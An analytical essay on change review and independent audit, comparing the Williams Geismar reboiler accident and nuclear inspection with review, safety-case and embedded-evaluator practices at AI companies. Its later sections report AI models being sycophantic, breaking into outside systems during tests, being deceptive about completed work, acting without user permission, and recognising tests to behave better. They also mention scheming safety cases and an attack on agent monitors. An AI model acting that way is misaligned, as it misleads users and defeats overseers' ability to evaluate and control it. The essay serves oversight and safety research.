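Since July 2026, a smaller NRC engineering inspection has taken over the work of 71111.17T and several other procedures. The 2025 procedure required a team to review at least seven screenings or evaluations every four years. The new inspection takes place every three years and has no minimum number. A team could spend its whole visit on screenings, but three of the five sample plans in the new procedure set aside five of 175 hours for one screening or evaluation, and the other two set aside none.

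### Williams Geismar, 2001 to 2013

On 13 June 2013 a heat exchanger burst at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries. *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), traces the accident back 12 years.

The plant separated propylene from propane in a tall column. Two heat exchangers, called reboilers, used hot water to boil the propane. Both originally ran all the time, with an open path to the relief valve on top of the column. In early 2001 Williams installed valves so that staff could clean one reboiler while the other kept running. Closing a reboiler's valves also cut it off from the relief valve. If hot water then flowed through a reboiler full of liquid propane, the propane would expand until the steel burst.

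A reviewer would have seen that something was wrong just by comparing the dates. Staff installed the valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February 2001, but they did not open the change record until 2 March. It was not fully approved until 6 April, more than six weeks after the restart.

Six departments had ticked "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a checklist. They answered that the change needed no hazard study, that nobody had to lock the valves open and that the existing operating procedures were adequate. But the start-up procedure was a general one from 1996, which assumed that the process fluid ran inside a reboiler's tubes, and in these reboilers the fluid ran outside the tubes. Anyone who checked the answer about procedures against the start-up procedure could have noticed the mismatch.

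The safety review before the restart used a form with 21 questions. Managers approved the form even though nobody had answered the questions about whether a hazard study was complete, whether operators had been trained, or whether the path to the relief valves was locked open. These blanks are good evidence of a poor review, but if a reviewer had reported only the blanks, staff might have filled them in and left the reboilers unprotected.

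In 2006 a hazard study team identified the danger and recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Staff marked this action complete in January 2010, but they had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use, so the standby reboiler was still cut off. They also hadn't opened a change record for the lock, so a reviewer who sampled only change records would never have found it.

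The next hazard study, in 2011, relied on the tracking system, and nobody checked the equipment. The team listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard, rated a rupture as "improbable" and asked for an updated drawing. In May 2012 the employee in charge of engineering records noticed that the plant's list required a lock only on the reboiler in use. The employee added a note to the drawing, and managers closed that action too.

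A reviewer could have checked the 2006 action in a few minutes by walking to the standby reboiler and looking for the lock. But the reviewer would also have needed to know how the plant ran. The outside specialist who led the 2006 study wrongly thought that both reboilers operated at once, which probably led to the unusual recommendation that staff then misunderstood.

By June 2013 the standby reboiler had been idle for 16 months, and propane had got into it unnoticed. A supervisor investigating a drop in water flow probably opened the reboiler's hot-water valves. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later.

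Williams has since fitted a relief valve to each reboiler. Its departments now review each change together instead of passing the change record from desk to desk. Staff told the CSB that these meetings find more hazards. This is plausible, though a team also carried out a hazard study in 2001 and concluded that closing the valves would cause only a minor upset. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the board also wanted an expert independent of the site to lead an assessment at least every three years.

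### Signs of a rubber stamp

Some patterns in a set of records suggest that reviewers aren't testing much, but all of them can have innocent explanations.

| Sign | How it can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers almost never reject a change | Owners may fix or withdraw bad proposals after an informal conversation | Whether the first drafts differ from the approved versions |
| Many assessments use identical wording | Staff may have made the same change to 20 identical pumps | Whether the pumps and their uses really are the same |
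| Approval comes after the work | There may have been an emergency, or someone entered the date late | The repair order and the plant's rules for emergency changes |
| The reviewer signed too quickly to have read the file | The reviewer may have studied the change at a meeting and opened the file only to sign it | Notes from the meeting and any questions the reviewer asked |

A record without these signs may be no better than one with them. A reviewer who leaves a file open over lunch appears to have spent an hour on it. If managers require reviewers to reject 5% of changes, reviewers can meet the target by sending files back for missing signatures. The signs are more useful for deciding which records to read closely than for judging a reviewer.

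### Planted errors

A more direct test is to give reviewers a change known to be unsafe. A tester copies the record of a sound change, edits the copy to replace a valve that passes 13,000 kilograms an hour with one that passes 9,000, and puts it in the reviewer's normal queue. Airports use a similar test, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags.

The tester has to be able to withdraw a record with a planted error before a fitter acts on it. The test should also count how many sound changes the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Measuring a reviewer's catch rate accurately takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

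Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because the tester can plant only mistakes that someone has thought of. A wrong number in a table is easier to spot than a larger heater that nobody mentioned. A good score is therefore only weak evidence that the reviewer would catch the heater, though a bad score is strong evidence of a problem. Testing the independent reviewer the same way would give some basis for a figure like the 50% in the sampling example.

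Reviewers may resent being tricked, or waste time looking for traps. It would help to tell them that tests will happen, but not when, and to use the results to improve the reviews rather than punish people.

### The power to stop a change

A company may not act on a hazard even after a reviewer finds it. In 2008 Williams hired an engineering firm to check the relief valves at Geismar. The firm's engineer saw that the reboilers had no protection when the new valves were closed. She e-mailed a Williams project engineer two ways to fix the problem. Williams opened no new action item because it thought its 2006 plan would solve it.

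She was right and worked for another company, but she could only give advice. If she could have kept the standby reboiler out of service until someone showed her a lock or a relief valve, a plan to fit one later would not have been enough. Production could have continued, because staff already bolted metal plates into the pipes to isolate a reboiler for cleaning, and they could have isolated the standby the same way while the other reboiler ran.

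A reviewer can stop a change more easily before it goes into use, by withholding approval. Under 71111.17T, NRC inspectors reviewed changes that owners had already made. By then, stopping a change may mean shutting down equipment that the plant depends on, so the reviewer needs better evidence and will face more resistance.

Reviewers who can put changes on hold will sometimes stop safe ones, and the delay can be expensive. A company can limit the cost by letting one named senior manager overrule the reviewer, with written reasons, as NASA's administrator did when he launched Discovery. The manager then can't deny knowing about the objection. If the manager instead promises to fix the problem, the reviewer should lift the hold only after seeing the repair. At Geismar, that would have meant seeing that the standby reboiler's valve was locked open.

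## Who reviews changes inside AI companies

A reviewer could go and look for the missing lock at Geismar, but a dangerous change at an AI company may be one line in a settings file, edited in a few seconds. The person who decides whether the change is safe usually works for the company, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators in late 2026.

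### What counts as a change

The most visible change is a new version of a model. Staff can also alter how a model behaves without retraining it, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message. They can change a training environment, meaning the tasks a model practises on and the rules that score its attempts. They can change the network settings of the computers they test models on, or loosen a safeguard such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. And they can rewrite the safety policy, which determines how much review the other changes get.

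OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, also screens changes. It covers a new or updated deployment only if the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. The thresholds, High and Critical, concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, significant changes in how customers can use an existing model (such as letting them fine-tune it), and small updates that bring an "unexpectedly" large gain in capability.

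Staff can't know that a gain is unexpectedly large until they test for it. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold also ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless staff have reason to believe its capability has jumped. In doubtful cases an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the framework applies. This is better than the arrangement at San Onofre, where Edison's own staff answered the screening questions, but the committee can only decide cases that somebody refers to it.

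A separate security clause covers ordinary changes to computer systems. For models at the High threshold, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, document, test and approve every change before it goes live, and to be able to reverse it. Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person. In a chemical plant, these controls would be called management of change. Neither OpenAI's clause nor OSHA's rule for chemical plants requires any approver to come from outside the team that wants the change.

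### OpenAI's chain of review

Before a covered release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, they also prepare a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several departments, reads both reports. It can recommend release or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can examine the decision, and the board can reverse it.

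OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, because the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". So the group can advise and leave a record, but it can't hold up a release. After Columbia, NASA's technical reviewers could take a dispute up their own chain of command. At OpenAI, a dispute can go up only one step, to a person who is also responsible for the company's revenue. Still, a named executive makes the decision and the board can reverse it, so it is at least easy to hold someone responsible.

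The framework is also vague about how sure reviewers must be. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right, because one reviewer could require a safeguard to stop 99% of attacks while another accepted 80%, and both would be following the policy.

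OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards and little new testing of them, because staff can reuse what earlier releases had. This saves a lot of work when two models are alike. But a filter that held against last year's model may not hold against one that is better at getting around it, and an assessment that carries over the old result would make the same kind of mistake as reusing the old relief figure in the valve example.

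Accounts also differ on who now assesses risks at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that the work is divided by subject. Specialists may well assess their own subjects better under this arrangement, but they could each miss a danger that needs two capabilities at once, as Boeing's teams did with MCAS, unless Jain or someone working for her looks for it.

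David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. In an essay published on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He blames the culture more than any missing rule, and wants AI companies to have the layered protection against human error that nuclear plants and busy airports have. California's attorney general alleges something similar in a lawsuit. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson is only one source, but he was better placed than most to know whether a report had ever slowed a launch.

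### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in much the same way in 2025. Staff wrote reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decision. They then shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

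Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, including its 2025 version, has the company's internal governance bodies decide whether the safety case is adequate for a model that has reached a critical capability level.

All three companies have senior people review a model before its release. These reviewers are mostly separate from the team that built the model, but they share the company's interest in releasing it, and at OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive takes part in the decision.

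### Who can change the rules

A company that can rewrite its safety policy can make a review easier to pass by changing what it has to show. OpenAI has two such policies. The first is the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. OpenAI added the second on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union.

The last part of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership or any of five senior officers can propose an update. The officers are the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates the framework needs. "Material" updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the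 board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight". OpenAI publishes each material change and the reasons for it within 30 days of making it. It also reassesses the whole framework at least once a year.

This procedure is fuller than many plants' procedures for changing their own rules, and the published reasons should discourage quiet weakening. But the clause, headed "Update and approval process", doesn't name anyone who approves changes. It gives the two boards material updates but no vote. The clause also doesn't define "material", so whoever makes that judgement effectively screens what the boards receive. People outside the company may learn of a change up to a month after it takes effect. The Preparedness Framework is clearer about who approves changes to it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides.

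Another clause in the newer framework would have helped in the valve example. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it has to write down the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. A plant that had done this for its relief valve might have listed the installation of a larger heater. OpenAI also has to decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A month's delay is reasonable, but planned releases slip, and then somebody has to remember that the old report is still in use.

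GPT-6 Astra showed the limits of writing rules in advance. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, and much of the text dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and set out the stronger safeguards it would require. The announcement still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

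OpenAI paused work in the meantime, including its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A careful industrial plant would do the same. But the people setting the standard already knew which model had to meet it, which makes it hard to set a standard without bias.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

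OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. As a precaution, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity, the first release it had classed that way. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking its own policy by using the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

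The argument depends on a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column describes the risk that a model with High cyber capability could defeat OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. The next column lists what OpenAI has to do, including safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, with no condition attached to that entry.

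OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not think this model had. That limit makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to do harm. But the critics' reading fits the text better. The autonomy condition is part of the description of the risk, and elsewhere the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response for a model with High capability in *any* category, though only as a "potential" one.

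If the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. Instead, the company that wanted to release the model also decided what the rule meant. Edison did much the same when it argued that switching from one calculation program to another only revised an existing method. The Safety Advisory Group already makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model, and it would be a small change to have the group also rule in writing, before a release, on what the framework requires.

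### GPT-4o and the testers who felt uneasy

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is a clearer case because the company later admitted that it had made the wrong decision. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, ten days after the new Preparedness Framework. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

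In an account published that May, OpenAI said the new version had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried it while others kept the old one. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they hadn't identified flattery as the problem. OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy. The company decided to go by the positive test results despite the testers' concerns.

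The A/B test was worse than uninformative about sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with, so the flaw itself could raise the model's score. In Rae and Alexander's terms, the test was blind to this flaw. The testers were the only part of the review that could have stopped the update, and their only evidence was a feeling.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it can't measure them well and the A/B tests look good. This addresses the cause of the failure but makes launch decisions harder, because testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a model that is fine. A company would ship very little if it always deferred to them, but always requiring measurements would repeat the mistake. A sensible middle course would be to ask the testers for examples, then spend a few days turning them into a test.

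The Preparedness Framework would probably not have caught the update either, since flattery isn't one of the capabilities it tracks. The framework deals with mass casualties and losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, so this omission isn't really a fault. But it means that a change can skip the most demanding review for good reasons and still harm people.

### Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Reviewers had seen the change to GPT-4o, but xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation and circumvented the company's review process for such changes.

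xAI promised further checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. A written rule had plainly not been enough. What matters is whether the software will accept a change that only one person has approved, and an outsider can't see that from a promise. Publishing the prompts is more useful than it may sound, because thousands of strangers can then notice an odd instruction, though only after it has gone live and only if the published version matches the one in use.

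Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours, and it is not publicly known whether anyone reviewed it. A review that covered only the prompt would have missed this change, just as a reviewer who sampled only change records at Geismar would have missed the lock.

### Test environments and training runs

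The serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing and training, before anyone had proposed releasing the models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September, a faulty network configuration gave a model in training limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. Anthropic also found that its models had breached outside systems during misconfigured evaluations.

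There can be a good reason to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Testing a model that refuses dangerous requests doesn't reveal how dangerous it would be if someone got past the refusals, so the Preparedness Framework calls for tests on a version that hardly ever refuses. The isolation of the test environment then has to prevent harm with little help from refusals. At a plant, switching off one protection for a test would be a temporary change, and somebody should ask what happens if the remaining protection fails. Nearly all the framework's examples of what it covers involve releasing or using a model. Its security clause on change management fits a test network's settings better, but that clause doesn't specify who approves changes.

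On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published a proposal to bring training under review. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

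The review procedure in this proposal is stronger than the one for releases. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, someone else must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the safety case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on that case.

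The dissent is the most promising part because it gives one person the job of proving the others wrong, which Leveson thought safety cases lacked. How much it adds will depend on who writes it, since the Chinese phrase could mean another member of the same team or of a different one, and a colleague from the same team is likely to share its assumptions. The vetoes should help too, although three executives who read the same document may all miss what it leaves out. OpenAI said the guidelines were still being put into practice and were likely to change.

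By 18 November, OpenAI had extended the idea to a model's whole life cycle. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and from there to the public. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which leaves open how often it will.

Researchers from older industries have doubts about the whole effort. Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argued in 2026 that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed neglect established practice in safety assurance. Habli isn't hostile to the method, since he is one of the York researchers who defend safety cases against Leveson. The complaint seems fair as a warning, because the Nimrod safety case failed even though it also had a recognised format, an independent adviser and a sign-off meeting. OpenAI's dissent report draws on the right lesson from such cases, but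 nobody has yet published evidence of how well the report works.

### When a review says no

A review that never stops anything may be a rubber stamp. OpenAI did stop a release in September 2026, when it scrapped plans to ship GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Jain says the release was scrapped because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and because it pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission.

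This is good evidence that the review can separate some bad models from better ones. In April 2025 OpenAI had put good user scores ahead of its testers' unease. This time it had measurements of the fault itself, which must have made it easier to refuse. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by refusing, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the underlying model could be reused for later versions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as normal and said the model would not have been good for users. The review would face a harder test if reviewers distrusted a model that customers loved.

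Reviewers also have to feel safe objecting. News emerged on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following proper procedures. The researchers replied that they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal was terrifying for their remaining colleagues, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. An OpenAI manager said the company doesn't fire people for raising concerns, and agreed with the researchers' main recommendation that people should be able to follow a model's reasoning step by step.

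The public record doesn't show who is right. A company has to protect secrets, and an employee can raise a valid concern and break a reasonable rule in the same message. But even if OpenAI was entitled to dismiss them, a tester with a vague worry about the next model may now hesitate to share it with anyone outside the company.

### More code than anyone can read

The changes discussed so far were ones that somebody at least thought of as decisions. AI companies also make many small changes to their software, and their own models now write much of it. The usual reassurance is that code quality has held up, because reviewers still merge (accept into the main software) and later revert (undo) about the same shares of changes as before.

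Suppose a company's engineers propose 1,000 changes a month, merge 90% of them and later revert 2% of those merged. That makes 900 merged changes and 18 reverted ones. With AI, they propose 3,000 a month and both rates stay the same, so they merge 2,700 and revert 54. If the reviewers still have a total of 500 hours a month, the time available for each proposed change falls from 30 minutes to 10.

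The flat revert rate suggests that obvious breakages are no more common per change than before, though there are three times as many in total. We can learn very little from the flat merge rate, because careful reviewers of good code and hurried reviewers of worse code could both accept 90% of changes.

Neither rate captures the changes that matter most here. Engineers revert a change when something stops working and they trace the fault to it. A change that switches off a log, or gives a test machine more network access than it needs, breaks nothing and may even speed up everyone's work a little. If 1% of merged changes had a flaw of this kind before the surge and 3% do after it, the number of flawed changes rises from nine a month to 81, while the revert rate stays at 2%.

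The company could look for those flaws by having another team re-review a random sample of merged changes. It could also plant harmless faults and compare the share reviewers catch with the share they caught when they had half an hour for each change.

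## Independent review of AI companies

The people who re-review merged changes need to report to someone who loses nothing when they find a flaw. At an AI company, they could report to the board of directors. A research group, an audit firm or a state can also do the reviewing from outside the company.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors, who are standard at banks and listed companies, check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what they might do at an AI company. A chief audit executive would propose a plan of audits based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. This should prevent the head of a research team from keeping an awkward subject off the plan.

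The audits could cover the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. Auditors would check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect the model's actual behavior and whether its filters block what they should. They would also check the surrounding systems' access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. On governance, they would look at who can approve a release, who can override a safeguard and how employees can escalate concerns.

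System audits come closest to examining ordinary change records. An auditor who tests the logging on a live system could notice that someone had switched off a log, even if nobody opened a record for it. But Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. They are probably right, so a company that wants an easy start has a reason to begin by auditing its committees and sign-offs. It could then get the kind of audit Michael Power described, which checks the system of control but not the work itself.

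Auditors need access to logs and code, as well as policies, reports and staff, to find unrecorded changes. Every extra person with that access is a security risk. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting how long the access lasts. They also favour a team in which an internal chief works with outside specialists, so that the company can decide who sees the most sensitive material.

Choosing how often to audit is harder. By one estimate, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would arrive after about three releases. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better but interrupt staff more.

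An internal auditor normally can't hold a release and has to persuade the board to act. That could work at OpenAI if the auditor's report arrives in time, because the board there can reverse a release decision. The proposal is a design and includes no results from an AI company that has tried it. Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI companies in 2024, worried that auditors might not stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

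### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

If a company publishes its safety argument, outsiders can review it with hardly any help from the company. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which it argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. A model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do that, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

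*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four months of one person's work in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

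Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and listed concerns, which takes little effort and helps stop reviewers from picking up each other's blind spots. The team then asked what the safety case covered and which decision it supported, wrote its own description of the system, and worked out for itself how the system could lead to severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, checked every step and criticised each other's work. The team also wrote the three best arguments it could find for the opposite conclusion.

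The reviewers found some basic points unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they supplied their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. It was published without the engineering documents that normally support a safety case, such as a hazard analysis, if those documents existed.

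DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In one objection, the reviewers cited two software changes that did great damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

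CrowdStrike's update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, which shows that a single accepted change can do severe harm when ordinary checks fail. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold. Both cases were accidents, so they are only indirect evidence about sabotage.

The reviewers advise others to ask the developer for the purpose of the safety case, definitions of its terms, a description of the system and where it will run, the hazard analysis, and the period for which the argument holds. The period is easy to forget, but it matters because developers keep training models to be more capable, and some of the skills a model must lack for DeepMind's argument to hold also make it more useful. The reviewers also recommend that outsiders analyze for themselves how harm could happen and compare their analysis with the developer's. They say that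 one of their methods, a formal weighing of the evidence, was a helpful exercise but gave results they couldn't use directly.

This was a far better review than QinetiQ's of the Nimrod, because these reviewers read the document and critically examined its assumptions. But they had no change records and couldn't trace claims back to DeepMind's own files. They published in April 2026, when the model had been in use for about a year, so they could not have stopped its release.

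Reviewers can get closer if the developer cooperates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has worked more directly with Anthropic to review Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Featured Research* lists three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026, and an exercise in which METR attacked the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents.

### Four levels of assurance

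Full company audits would give outsiders regular access to private records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine an AI company's software, hardware and decision-making together, including the models it uses only internally. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams before heading the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

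The proposal ranks audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which depends largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more private information. The auditor relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
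- **AAL-3** means that the auditor takes still less for granted while examining the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks.
- **AAL-4** lets the auditor rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything that matters.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

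In the valve example, an AAL-1 auditor would probably receive the 8,500 figure and a valve to test. An AAL-2 auditor might also get the old calculation and the maintenance records. An AAL-4 auditor could be confident that nobody was hiding the larger heater, but would still have to look for honest mistakes like the engineer's.

The proposal is strongest on what happens after an audit. Every finding would include a list of the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. A major change, such as a new release, would prompt another review, and software would monitor settings for drift.

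Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company. After the Gujarat experiment, that seems like the first thing to settle. The auditors would not have a veto. Brundage and colleagues hope instead that insurers and government buyers will press companies to be audited. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies. They would benefit from more of this work, but they also know what current reviewers can't see.

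### From a few days to employee-like access

Outside evaluators have often had only a few days with a finished model. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

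Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Giving evaluators more time with a finished model may not solve the problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and could behave better as a result. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Evaluators therefore have good reason to examine how a company trained a model and what its staff saw during training.

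On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with what he called "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models do what their developers intend. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit such evaluators.

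### Anthropic and Accenture

Six days later Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They should be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff.

If Anthropic keeps that promise, these evaluators have a good chance of getting access to change records, since an employee can often find out who changed a setting and ask why. They may also hear about unrecorded changes. But Anthropic said that many details were still unsettled, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also said that it remained responsible for the safety of its models, which suggests that the evaluators will report problems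 and Anthropic will decide how to respond.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments.

The two companies do other business together. Accenture has a group devoted to spreading Anthropic's AI among businesses, which Anthropic announced would involve about 30,000 Accenture staff. NPR noted that neither company addressed this possible conflict of interest in its press release on the evaluators.

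On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. They said that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and that its pay should not depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Short and Toffel's review linked business ties like this to more lenient audits.

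Accenture's defenders could reply that a very large firm can afford to lose one client. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other AI developers and that Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators. A second evaluator would help most if it had different business interests. Anthropic is talking to METR, which would fund its own work.

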